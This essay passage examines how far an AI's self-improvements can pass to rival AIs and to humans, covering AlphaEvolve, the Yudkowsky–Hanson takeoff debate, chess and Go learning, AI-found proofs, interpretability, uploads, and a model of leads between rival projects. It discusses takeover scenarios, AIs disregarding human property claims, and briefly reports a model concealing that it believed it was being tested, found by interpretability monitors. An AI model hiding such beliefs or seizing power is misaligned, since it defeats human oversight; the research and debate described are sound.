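AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has made improvements at several of these levels. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google has applied some of its discoveries to the systems that AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

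AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made an important piece of the training software 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It removed unnecessary bits from a multiplication circuit, which Google then included in the design of an upcoming chip.

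Another company could read a description of any of these changes but might not gain much from it. The best way to divide a matrix multiplication depends on the sizes of the matrices and on the chip. The scheduling rule suits Google's machines and the mix of jobs they run, and the circuit change is useful only to a chipmaker whose circuit has the same unnecessary bits. A rival would probably do better to run its own search on its own hardware, as Yudkowsky expected AIs to do with learned content.

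AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is much easier to share. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. The new method is a list of formulas, which anyone can check and use on any computer. About a month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

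Outside programmers also copied the method behind AlphaEvolve. DeepMind had published a description but not the code, and within weeks the programmers used that description to build OpenEvolve, an open version that can use models from other companies. A rival can therefore copy the search method even when it has no use for the particular improvements Google's search found.

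## What humans can and cannot take over from an AI's improvement

Birch's owner can copy Alder's new harness or retrain Birch with a better rule, but a human programmer who does the same job has no harness or training program to change. In 2008, Yudkowsky ranked AIs and humans by how hard it would be to pass an AI's improvements on to them. He called the barriers between AIs of different designs large, and those between an AI and an uploaded human "incredibly huge". He considered the barrier for biological humans "essentially absolute", unless a benevolent superintelligence with nanotechnology was already around to help, in which case he thought humanity would have won anyway.

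Yudkowsky assesses the brain as a piece of engineering. It has no documentation, and evolution did not build it for upgrades. Its owner can't modify it, and nobody can swap out a part while it runs. Its architecture is also completely different from anything that runs efficiently on modern processors, so an algorithm that suits an AI may not be able to run in a brain. An upload would inherit these faults, although a programmer could at least access its code. A biological brain is also slow, because Yudkowsky put the limit for a neuron at about a hundred cycles per second, whatever anyone discovers about thinking.

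He applied this even to the case most favourable to Hanson, where many AIs freely trade content, code and insights. He wrote that humans in that economy would be "like a country that no one can invest in", unable to adopt any of the new technologies.

### Trade and ownership

A country with backward technology can normally still trade, for reasons explained by David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Suppose Alder can check 1,000 programs or write 100 reports a day, while the programmer can check one program or write one report. Alder is far faster at both, but writing a report takes Alder as long as checking ten programs, and takes the programmer only as long as checking one. If the programmer writes a report and Alder checks five programs in return, both gain. Alder spends about seven minutes checking the programs instead of fourteen writing the report.

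Yudkowsky replied that Ricardo's theory would also rule out unemployment, which plainly exists. Hiring somebody takes time and effort, because the employer has to train them, watch them and check their work. If Alder needs more than seven minutes to explain what the report should contain and correct the mistakes, Alder is better off writing it alone. Explaining also uses up more thinking time the faster the explainer runs. For a mind that runs ten thousand times as fast as a human one, an hour's conversation lasts more than a year. Alder could reduce this loss by doing other work between sentences, or by leaving the conversation to a slow copy that uses little computing power. But the programmer's answers would be no better, and Yudkowsky expected them to be mostly wrong.

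Hanson's answer applies even if humans aren't worth hiring. His 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values* compares life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have little to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who obey the law and respect property. He thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploads that doubles every month or so. Few humans in it can earn a wage, but those who own part of the economy get rich quickly. So the citizens of Yudkowsky's country can invest abroad even if nobody can invest in it.

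Owning shares in an AI company gives people part of what the AI's improvements produce, but it does not make them think better, and Hanson doesn't suggest that it would. People keep this income only as long as the AIs respect their claims. That seems most likely if there are many AIs of similar strength that need courts and contracts to deal with each other, because seizing human property would weaken rules they all rely on. A single AI far ahead of everything else would not need those rules. Hanson's reply is therefore stronger for a global takeoff than for a local one.

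### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Human minds may also be more open to an AI's improvements than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. When an AI discovers something, people might learn the result, the method behind it, or how to make the next discovery themselves. The best controlled test of this comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas inside AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach them to four grandmasters.

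AlphaZero can't describe its ideas, so the researchers looked for them in the values that pass between its layers. They took positions where AlphaZero had a plan and recorded a layer's values, z, along the moves it preferred and along a worse line that its search had rejected. They then looked for a list of multipliers, v, such that

v · z (preferred line) ≥ v · z (rejected line)

at each step, while keeping the multipliers as small and as few as possible. The resulting v stands for something that AlphaZero's plans contain more of than the alternatives do.

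Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and only if they could teach it to another AI. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an AI that lacked it on positions that showed it strongly, then checked whether that AI chose better moves in new positions. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

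Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, which nobody explained in words. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's calculations | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
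| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by a single puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. But the scoring may have hidden some learning, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

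One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first placed it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back. In one line AlphaZero calculated, this small weakness justified a queen sacrifice four moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, but later solved two of four new ones.

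A grandmaster did not learn another of AlphaZero's concepts, which involved taking space on the board without hurrying to win back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed some of the ideas behind it, and in a later puzzle rejected the correct move because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people overlook some plans because they learn rules of thumb that AlphaZero was never taught, such as getting the king to safety early.

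The four grandmasters learned part of a method, since they used it in positions they had never seen. They did not learn AlphaZero's way of finding such methods, which required a network, a search and an enormous number of practice games. The same kind of example taught both another AI and these players, who were among the best in the world. A message that changes an AI's weights can therefore sometimes teach a human too, if it is short enough and the human already knows a great deal.

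### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players, though without a controlled experiment. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and by 2017 there were other superhuman programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the best alternative. A smaller shortfall meant a better move.

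The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence different from every earlier game in their data. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were 0.61 points worse on their quality index than other moves by the same players at the same stage. Afterwards, they were 0.09 points worse, because the new moves had improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60.

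Go players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved in much the same way. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21, so memorised openings were no longer much use. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the best line, which would have interrupted any memorised sequence.

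This is good evidence that professionals learned something they could apply on their own, though it doesn't show exactly what. They may have absorbed the programs' ideas, become more willing to experiment, or benefited from practising with a program that immediately shows how bad a mistake is. There is also no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but it is very unlikely that some other cause ended a 66-year plateau at just that time.

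Go players who learned from the programs even got a little better at finding new ideas, and their own new moves improved. Practice changed their brains without any redesign, as it does when people learn to read, and the programs supplied far better examples and corrections than any human teacher had. But the players did not acquire AlphaGo's network or its search, and they still could not compete with the programs.

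### A proof that nobody has read

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. If Go is a guide, mathematicians might get better as a result. However, an AI's proof may be too long for anyone to read, whereas a Go player can take in a program's move at a glance.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is the extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification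 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that people still had to make sure that the statement at the top was really the Riemann hypothesis. They read this short statement and left checking the proof to computers. Experts had already vetted a version of the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

That was enough for humanity to gain the result, and anyone can now use it. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that is certain to be correct and fast if a more general form of the hypothesis holds, and the new proof covers that form too. The test decides whether a number n is prime by running a simple check with every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 checks for a 100-digit number. A programmer can rely on the test without knowing anything about the proof. The result is declarative knowledge, like Alder's proof about the sorting routine.

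The method is another matter. Alpöge released no written version because those he had ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the Lean proof with his own computer checks, and has kept track of attempts to make it readable. The table is based on Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*:

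| Version | Date | Length | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Complete |
| Written guide, second version | 22 November | 265 pages | Leaves 13 hypotheses unproved |
| Shorter Lean proof, compact edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Complete |
| Shorter Lean proof, readable edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Complete |

Someone reading eight hours a day at ten seconds a line would need about sixteen years to finish the original, but less than four weeks to finish the compact edition. Luke Sernau, an Anthropic employee, produced the shorter versions with colleagues and Claude, so AI helped shorten a proof that AI had helped make so long. But a person who can read the proof in four weeks may still be unable to follow it. Rubinstein wrote the guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three companies'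 AIs. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality about sums over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to the 13 hypotheses, but it still depends on the Lean code for those hypotheses.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three results from the same day by how "digested" they were. First was a result about the equations of fluid flow, which had both a human-readable proof and a Lean version. The Riemann proof was last, and Torres reports that Scott Aaronson, who studies the theory of computing, expects it to take years to distil its ideas.

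### A proof that people have understood

Aaronson has a more direct interest in another proof from that month, which concerns a conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. They considered polynomials whose inputs are bits (zeros and ones) and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has low degree and its output varies noticeably, at least one input bit must noticeably influence the output.

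They wanted this because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after looking at its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on most inputs. It would look up the most influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat this until no bit has much influence, when the answer hardly depends on the bits it hasn't read. A quantum computer therefore couldn't answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one.

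A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with its own research system and an unreleased Claude model. When Aaronson wrote about the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he did not yet understand it, but he trusted it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. Four of these experts, at MIT and Stanford, had already written an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). It first proves a statement about routes between points, uses that to prove an inequality about pairs of inputs, and then works up to the conjecture, relating each main step to what specialists already knew. To make the ideas clearer, it proves a weaker bound than the original proof, which guaranteed an influence of roughly 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d.

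Here people gained the method as well as the result. A specialist can now try the same inequalities on other problems without any AI. This proof was much easier to pass on than the Riemann one, partly because it was short and partly because many researchers had spent years on the conjecture and knew the neighbouring results. It also helped that Blanc and colleagues worked to understand the proof and explain it, though they had some help from Anthropic's public models.

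On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is too hard to compute. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs had apparently been understood by anyone yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving this conjecture for as long as he had known her. In messages quoted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she described the paper containing the proof as impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for a central claim, it had to combine statements from all over the paper.

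Even a readable paper may not contain the method behind a computer-checked result. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, did not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, someone who studies the written proof learns a different argument from the one the computer verified.

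None of these proofs gives people the AI's ability to find the next one. Someone can follow every step of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof without knowing how to come up with it, just as Ryle's stupid player could hear any number of truths without becoming clever. Still, human skill contributed to some of the discoveries. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. People may remain important in guided work for some time, but the single-prompt results show how little they may have to contribute.

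Some mathematicians want to reward people for passing on methods. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread view that proofs always stood in for the real goal, human understanding, and can no longer do so if machines produce them without it. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", like the credit mathematicians have received for new proofs. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to use AI to explore a group of arguments in number theory, to improve human understanding instead of replacing it. These proposals address a shortage of explainers. An AI can produce proofs much faster than experts can explain them, so without more explainers, people will increasingly have results whose methods they haven't learned.

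### Translating what happens inside a model

Unlike a mathematical proof, Alder's knack for spotting suspicious code isn't written down, so the programmer needs somebody to work out what Alder's network responds to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to do this, as in the search for AlphaZero's concepts.

A more recent method produces the description in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn a list of internal values, h, into a piece of text. The other sees only the text and tries to recover the values:

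h → text → ĥ.

Training rewards the two copies for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original h. If the text leaves out something important, the second copy can't reconstruct it. Nothing in the training explicitly requires the text to be true or to make sense to people, so the two copies could settle on a private code. In practice, the texts read like plausible explanations, and they became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their main findings by other means.

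*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work. A complete account had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

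Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. It had seemed out of reach partly because of a theory called superposition, which holds that a network with too few units packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this theory was the wrong explanation for what researchers saw in a well-known image model. He found that after some ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights.

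Even a perfect translation would only describe Alder's knack to the programmer, without passing on the knack itself. If a note beside each suspicious line explained what Alder was responding to, such as a length that nobody had checked, the programmer could learn from thousands of these notes with practice, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's calculations. This would work only for patterns simple enough for a person to notice. If a pattern depends on small contributions from ten thousand features, humans might be unable to apply even a completely accurate description of it.

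The task may also become harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model does more of its work internally, people learn less from reading what it writes and depend more on translation.

### Using the skill without having it

People often don't need to learn an AI's skill, because they can use the AI. On the day of the Riemann announcement, for example, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was also meant to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. These readers benefited from the models' skill at checking long proofs, which few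 of them can have learned in that time.

Using the AI avoids Yudkowsky's barrier because it requires no change to anybody's brain. Users benefit from every improvement to the AI as soon as they have the new version. If Alder gets a better architecture, the programmer's results improve that day, whereas Birch would need to be rebuilt to benefit from it.

But the user must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Lean makes this easy for mathematics, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found or followed. Few other fields have anything like it. If an AI recommends a treaty or a new drug, people must understand the reasons, wait for the outcome, or trust the AI. The arrangement also ends when the user loses access to the AI. And if the AI does nearly all the work, the person slows it down, just as Alder lost seven minutes by hiring the programmer.

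### Connecting a brain to a computer

A direct connection to the brain might reduce this delay. Implants can already read some intentions. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman who had lost the ability to speak clearly. Electrodes in her brain let her produce 62 words a minute by trying to say them, with about one word in four wrong. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported a device for another patient that got over 97% of words right, at about half that speed. Conversation normally runs at around 160 words a minute, so these devices, though valuable to people who can't speak, would be slower than talking for anyone who can.

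Passing information into the brain is harder. Cochlear implants do this for hearing, but users often need months of practice to understand speech well. In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a blind woman who could recognise some letters through 96 electrodes in her visual cortex. A language model may pass 4,000 numbers between its layers for each token (a word or part of a word).

A faster connection would not solve the problem of translation. If engineers could send all 4,000 of those numbers into the programmer's cortex, there would be no reason to expect the programmer's neurons to respond to them as Alder's next layer does. This is the apple problem again, except that a brain is much harder to inspect or adjust than another AI. The brain would have to learn what the signals meant using its ordinary learning rule, as it does with a cochlear implant. An interface could therefore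 give people a quicker way to use an AI, and perhaps a new sense, but not a better learning rule or a larger cortex.

### Editing an upload

Uploading would make the brain's machinery accessible, which is why Yudkowsky placed uploads between AIs and biological humans. It is still very far off. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 600,000 times as many. An upload would also need more than a map. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how the worm's chemistry changes it, and simulating the worm's behaviour has proved difficult.

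If engineers solved these problems, an upload could benefit from some improvements immediately. A chip that ran the simulation ten times as fast would make the person think ten times as fast, with no redesign. The upload could also outlast any machine that ran it, so its knowledge would no longer be tied to one piece of hardware, which is the disadvantage Hinton sees in human knowledge compared with digital knowledge.

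Redesigning the upload's thinking would be much harder. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also assumes that people can copy uploads long before they understand them, and that only a few small adjustments to their minds turn out to be useful. Engineers could make a thousand copies, change each one slightly and keep the version that did best. This blind search might find improvements that nobody understood, but each failed experiment might harm a person.

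Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would trust an upload, which he called "a giant messy undocumented neural network". That is also a fair description of today's leading AIs, whose developers didn't write their weights and can't fully explain them. His ranking assumed that AIs would be made of code that was easier to understand and modify. In what they have learned in their weights, AIs therefore differ less from uploads than he expected in 2008. AIs still have an advantage, because their developers have a training program and nobody has one for a brain.

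Even a successful edit might not spread far among uploads. Copies of one person would start out identical, like copies of one model, so an edit that helped one would probably help the rest. Uploads of different people would differ, so engineers would have to work out the corresponding change for each person, unless they understood the improvement well enough to describe what it did.

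## How a delay in copying becomes a lead between rival projects

Most improvements an AI can make to itself can reach other AIs in some form, but they often arrive late or incomplete. Either problem gives the first AI a lead, but the two kinds of lead change differently over time. A simple model illustrates why, with numbers that are not estimates of anything real.

### A lead measured in doublings

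Suppose Alder and Birch start level. Measure ability in doublings, so that an AI one doubling ahead is twice as capable. Alder gains r doublings a year. A share p of each gain reaches Birch after a delay of L years, and Birch's developers add q doublings a year of their own. After t years, where t is at least L, their totals are

Alder: rt

Birch: pr(t − L) + qt.

Birch has received a share p only of what Alder had gained by time t − L. Subtracting one total from the other gives

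gap = prL + ((1 − p)r − q)t.

The term prL, which doesn't grow, comes from slow transfer. The rest of the lead comes from incomplete transfer and grows every year unless Birch makes up for the missing improvements with its own work.

Let Alder double its ability once a year and let the delay be half a year. If Birch eventually copies everything and adds nothing (p = 1, q = 0), it stays half a doubling behind, so Alder is always 1.41 times as capable. If only half of each gain reaches Birch and Birch adds a quarter of a doubling a year (p = 0.5, q = 0.25), the gap after four years is 0.25 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 doublings, or a factor of 2.4. The table shows how many times as capable as Birch Alder would be, and adds a case where everything spreads but Alder doubles its ability every month:

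| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but complete transfer | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Slow and incomplete transfer | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 6.73 |
| Slow but complete transfer, monthly doublings | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

After one year, the lead is the same size in the first two cases. In the third, Birch can use all of Alder's improvements and the delay is still half a year, but six doublings now happen in that time. A large lead therefore doesn't require incompatible designs.

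The model leaves out anything Alder might learn from Birch. If Birch copied everything and also added a quarter of a doubling a year, it would overtake Alder after two years under the formula, but by then Alder's owner would surely be copying Birch. The model also keeps the delay constant. Birch might use its growing abilities to copy faster, and if L fell as quickly as r rose, the lead would stay the same. But some of the delay comes from training runs, chip deliveries and other people's secrets, and a more capable Birch may not be able to shorten that part.

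### Seven days, or several years

In Yudkowsky's extremely local takeoff, a seven-day lead becomes a gap that nobody can close. At one doubling a year, a seven-day lead puts a project 1.3% ahead of its rival, and at one doubling a month it puts the project 17% ahead. To be ahead by a factor of 64, the project would have to double six times in those seven days, or once every 28 hours.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that progress was already roughly exponential while human brains stayed the same, so it should become faster than exponential once the researchers were improving too. In the model, r would then rise over time. If Birch copies everything, the gap is always whatever Alder gained during the last L years, so a lead of 41% could grow to a factor of 64 without copying becoming any harder. Even that lead is modest by Hanson's estimate that a takeover would require about 33 doublings, which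 fit into a half-year delay only if ability doubles every five or six days. Yudkowsky would expect a much smaller lead to be enough.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the usual lag between competing projects with the length of a takeoff. Lags in past technology races varied a lot. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but the United States launched a satellite only about four months after the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought that globalisation and better surveillance might shorten such lags but not eliminate them. A project that had chosen the worse of two approaches might need many months to switch, even if it could watch its rival closely.

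He concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if it took hours, days or weeks. If it took decades, several projects probably would, and if it took months or years, either outcome was possible. His conclusion, like Yudkowsky's later argument from high returns, depends much more on speed than on how similar the AIs are.

### How far behind the followers are

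The easiest real lag to measure is between closed models, whose owners keep the weights, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and compares when closed and open models reached the same level. It has also compared Chinese and US models the same way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts, for each open model, the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it.

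Two governments have run their own tests. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent hacking result.

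| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, estimate of October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, Chinese), general ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo (open, US), general ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 6 months |
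| Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking, 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind rather than eight. CAISI had fixed its own list of tests in advance and included some that were never public, so developers couldn't have prepared for them. *How far behind are open models?* also found that public tests understated the gap across many models, by almost a factor of two. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because the people running them often rent open models from outside companies, whose bugs can lower the models' scores.

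All these figures also measure the delay from a closed model's public release, although its owner may have had it for months by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. On this evidence, followers are probably three to eight months behind the models the leaders sell, and further behind those the leaders have not released.

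A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek had an even chance. If doubling the odds counts as doubling ability, GPT-5.5 was more than three and a half doublings ahead. By that measure, the illustration's rate of one doubling a year looks far too slow. But other scales would give other rates, so the lag in months is easier to compare between studies than the lead in ability.

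### What a steady lag can and cannot show

These lags are not direct measurements of L. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which in the model is the gap divided by r:

lag in time = pL + (1 − p − q/r)t.

If Birch copies everything and adds nothing, the lag equals L. But the lag would also be constant, at only half of L, if Birch copied half of Alder's gains and found the other half itself, since Birch doesn't have to wait for its own discoveries. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months in one estimate and four in the next, a small change given how fast both sides were moving. This suggests that copying and original work together have let the followers roughly keep pace, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

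scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warns that a model can catch up at programming while staying behind at other things. The same article distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones, and the distinction matters whenever the follower is slower. Take the case of incomplete transfer after four years. Looking back, Alder was at Birch's present level 1.25 years ago. But Birch is gaining only 0.75 doublings a year, so looking forward, it will need another 1.67 years to reach the level Alder has now.

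### Reproducing the first reasoning models

Reasoning models are one example of how long a rival needs to copy an advance. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It had learned by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but DeepSeek released its own open reasoning model, R1, 130 days later.

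How complete this copy was depends on the test. By Raschka's index, R1 matched the best closed model from 130 days earlier. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12 points below the first reasoning model, and open models did not close that gap until an updated R1 came out in May 2025, eight and a half months after that model's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test with unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had still not caught up with o1 after eleven months. DeepSeek seems to have reproduced the general idea quickly and the full skill much more slowly, a difference that a single figure for the delay does not show.

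Later advances seem to have spread faster. Cloutier and colleagues date the next era, of models that work as agents, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An open model passed its score after 4.8 months, and another passed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that with each new era, open models take half as long to match the era's first closed model, although a trend based on three eras could easily fail to continue.

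But the leaders have also been moving faster. The gap between major releases by the leading laboratories averaged 120 days in the reasoning era and 51 days in the agent era. The delay of eight and a half months in the reasoning era was long enough for about two new releases, while the delay of 4.8 to six months in the agent era was long enough for about three or four. Releases differ in size, so this count is only a rough measure of progress, but it fits the model, in which a shorter delay doesn't shrink the lead if the leader makes more progress during it.

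### How improvements get out

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a company with less computing power can keep up: making its own discoveries, reproducing a rival's, or training on the output of a rival's model. DeepSeek has made discoveries that others could use, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a method for training by trial and error that needs less computing power. But Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies discover things faster than large ones. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and the companies with the most computing power developed the modern language model and the reasoning model.

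A rival that copies a published design, as many did with the transformer, still has to train a network, which Epoch AI thinks might take three months. If so, even a company that learned of every design improvement on the day it appeared would be three months behind in using it. That delay would give the leader a 19% advantage if design improvements bring one doubling a year, and an eightfold advantage if they bring one a month.

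Sometimes an incomplete account is enough to copy from. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch AI also suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, where one company's success shows rivals that something is possible and worth their money, which helps them even if they learn nothing about the method.

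People who change jobs can take more with them, including the kind of tacit knowledge that Collins's laser builders could not put into their articles. Some move from leading companies to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral in France, and others move from universities to the largest companies. Higher pay tends to draw them towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

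Open weights and theft can pass on a whole trained model at once. When a company publishes its weights, the delay for anyone with enough hardware is just the download time, and the company can't take the weights back. Restricting who receives them may not contain them for long. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Thieves can also take designs. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

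The spread of discoveries helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a published trick makes everybody's training twice as efficient, that ratio stays the same. Leaders can also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying discoveries can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

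### The disputes over distillation

Training on a rival's outputs is more one-sided, because the follower benefits from training the leader has already paid for. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this could cut the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Much of the evidence comes from smaller "student" models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. In the model, p therefore depends partly on how large a network the follower can afford. Students may also do better on the usual tests than in general use, and a company that wants strong reasoning will probably still have to run its own trial-and-error training.

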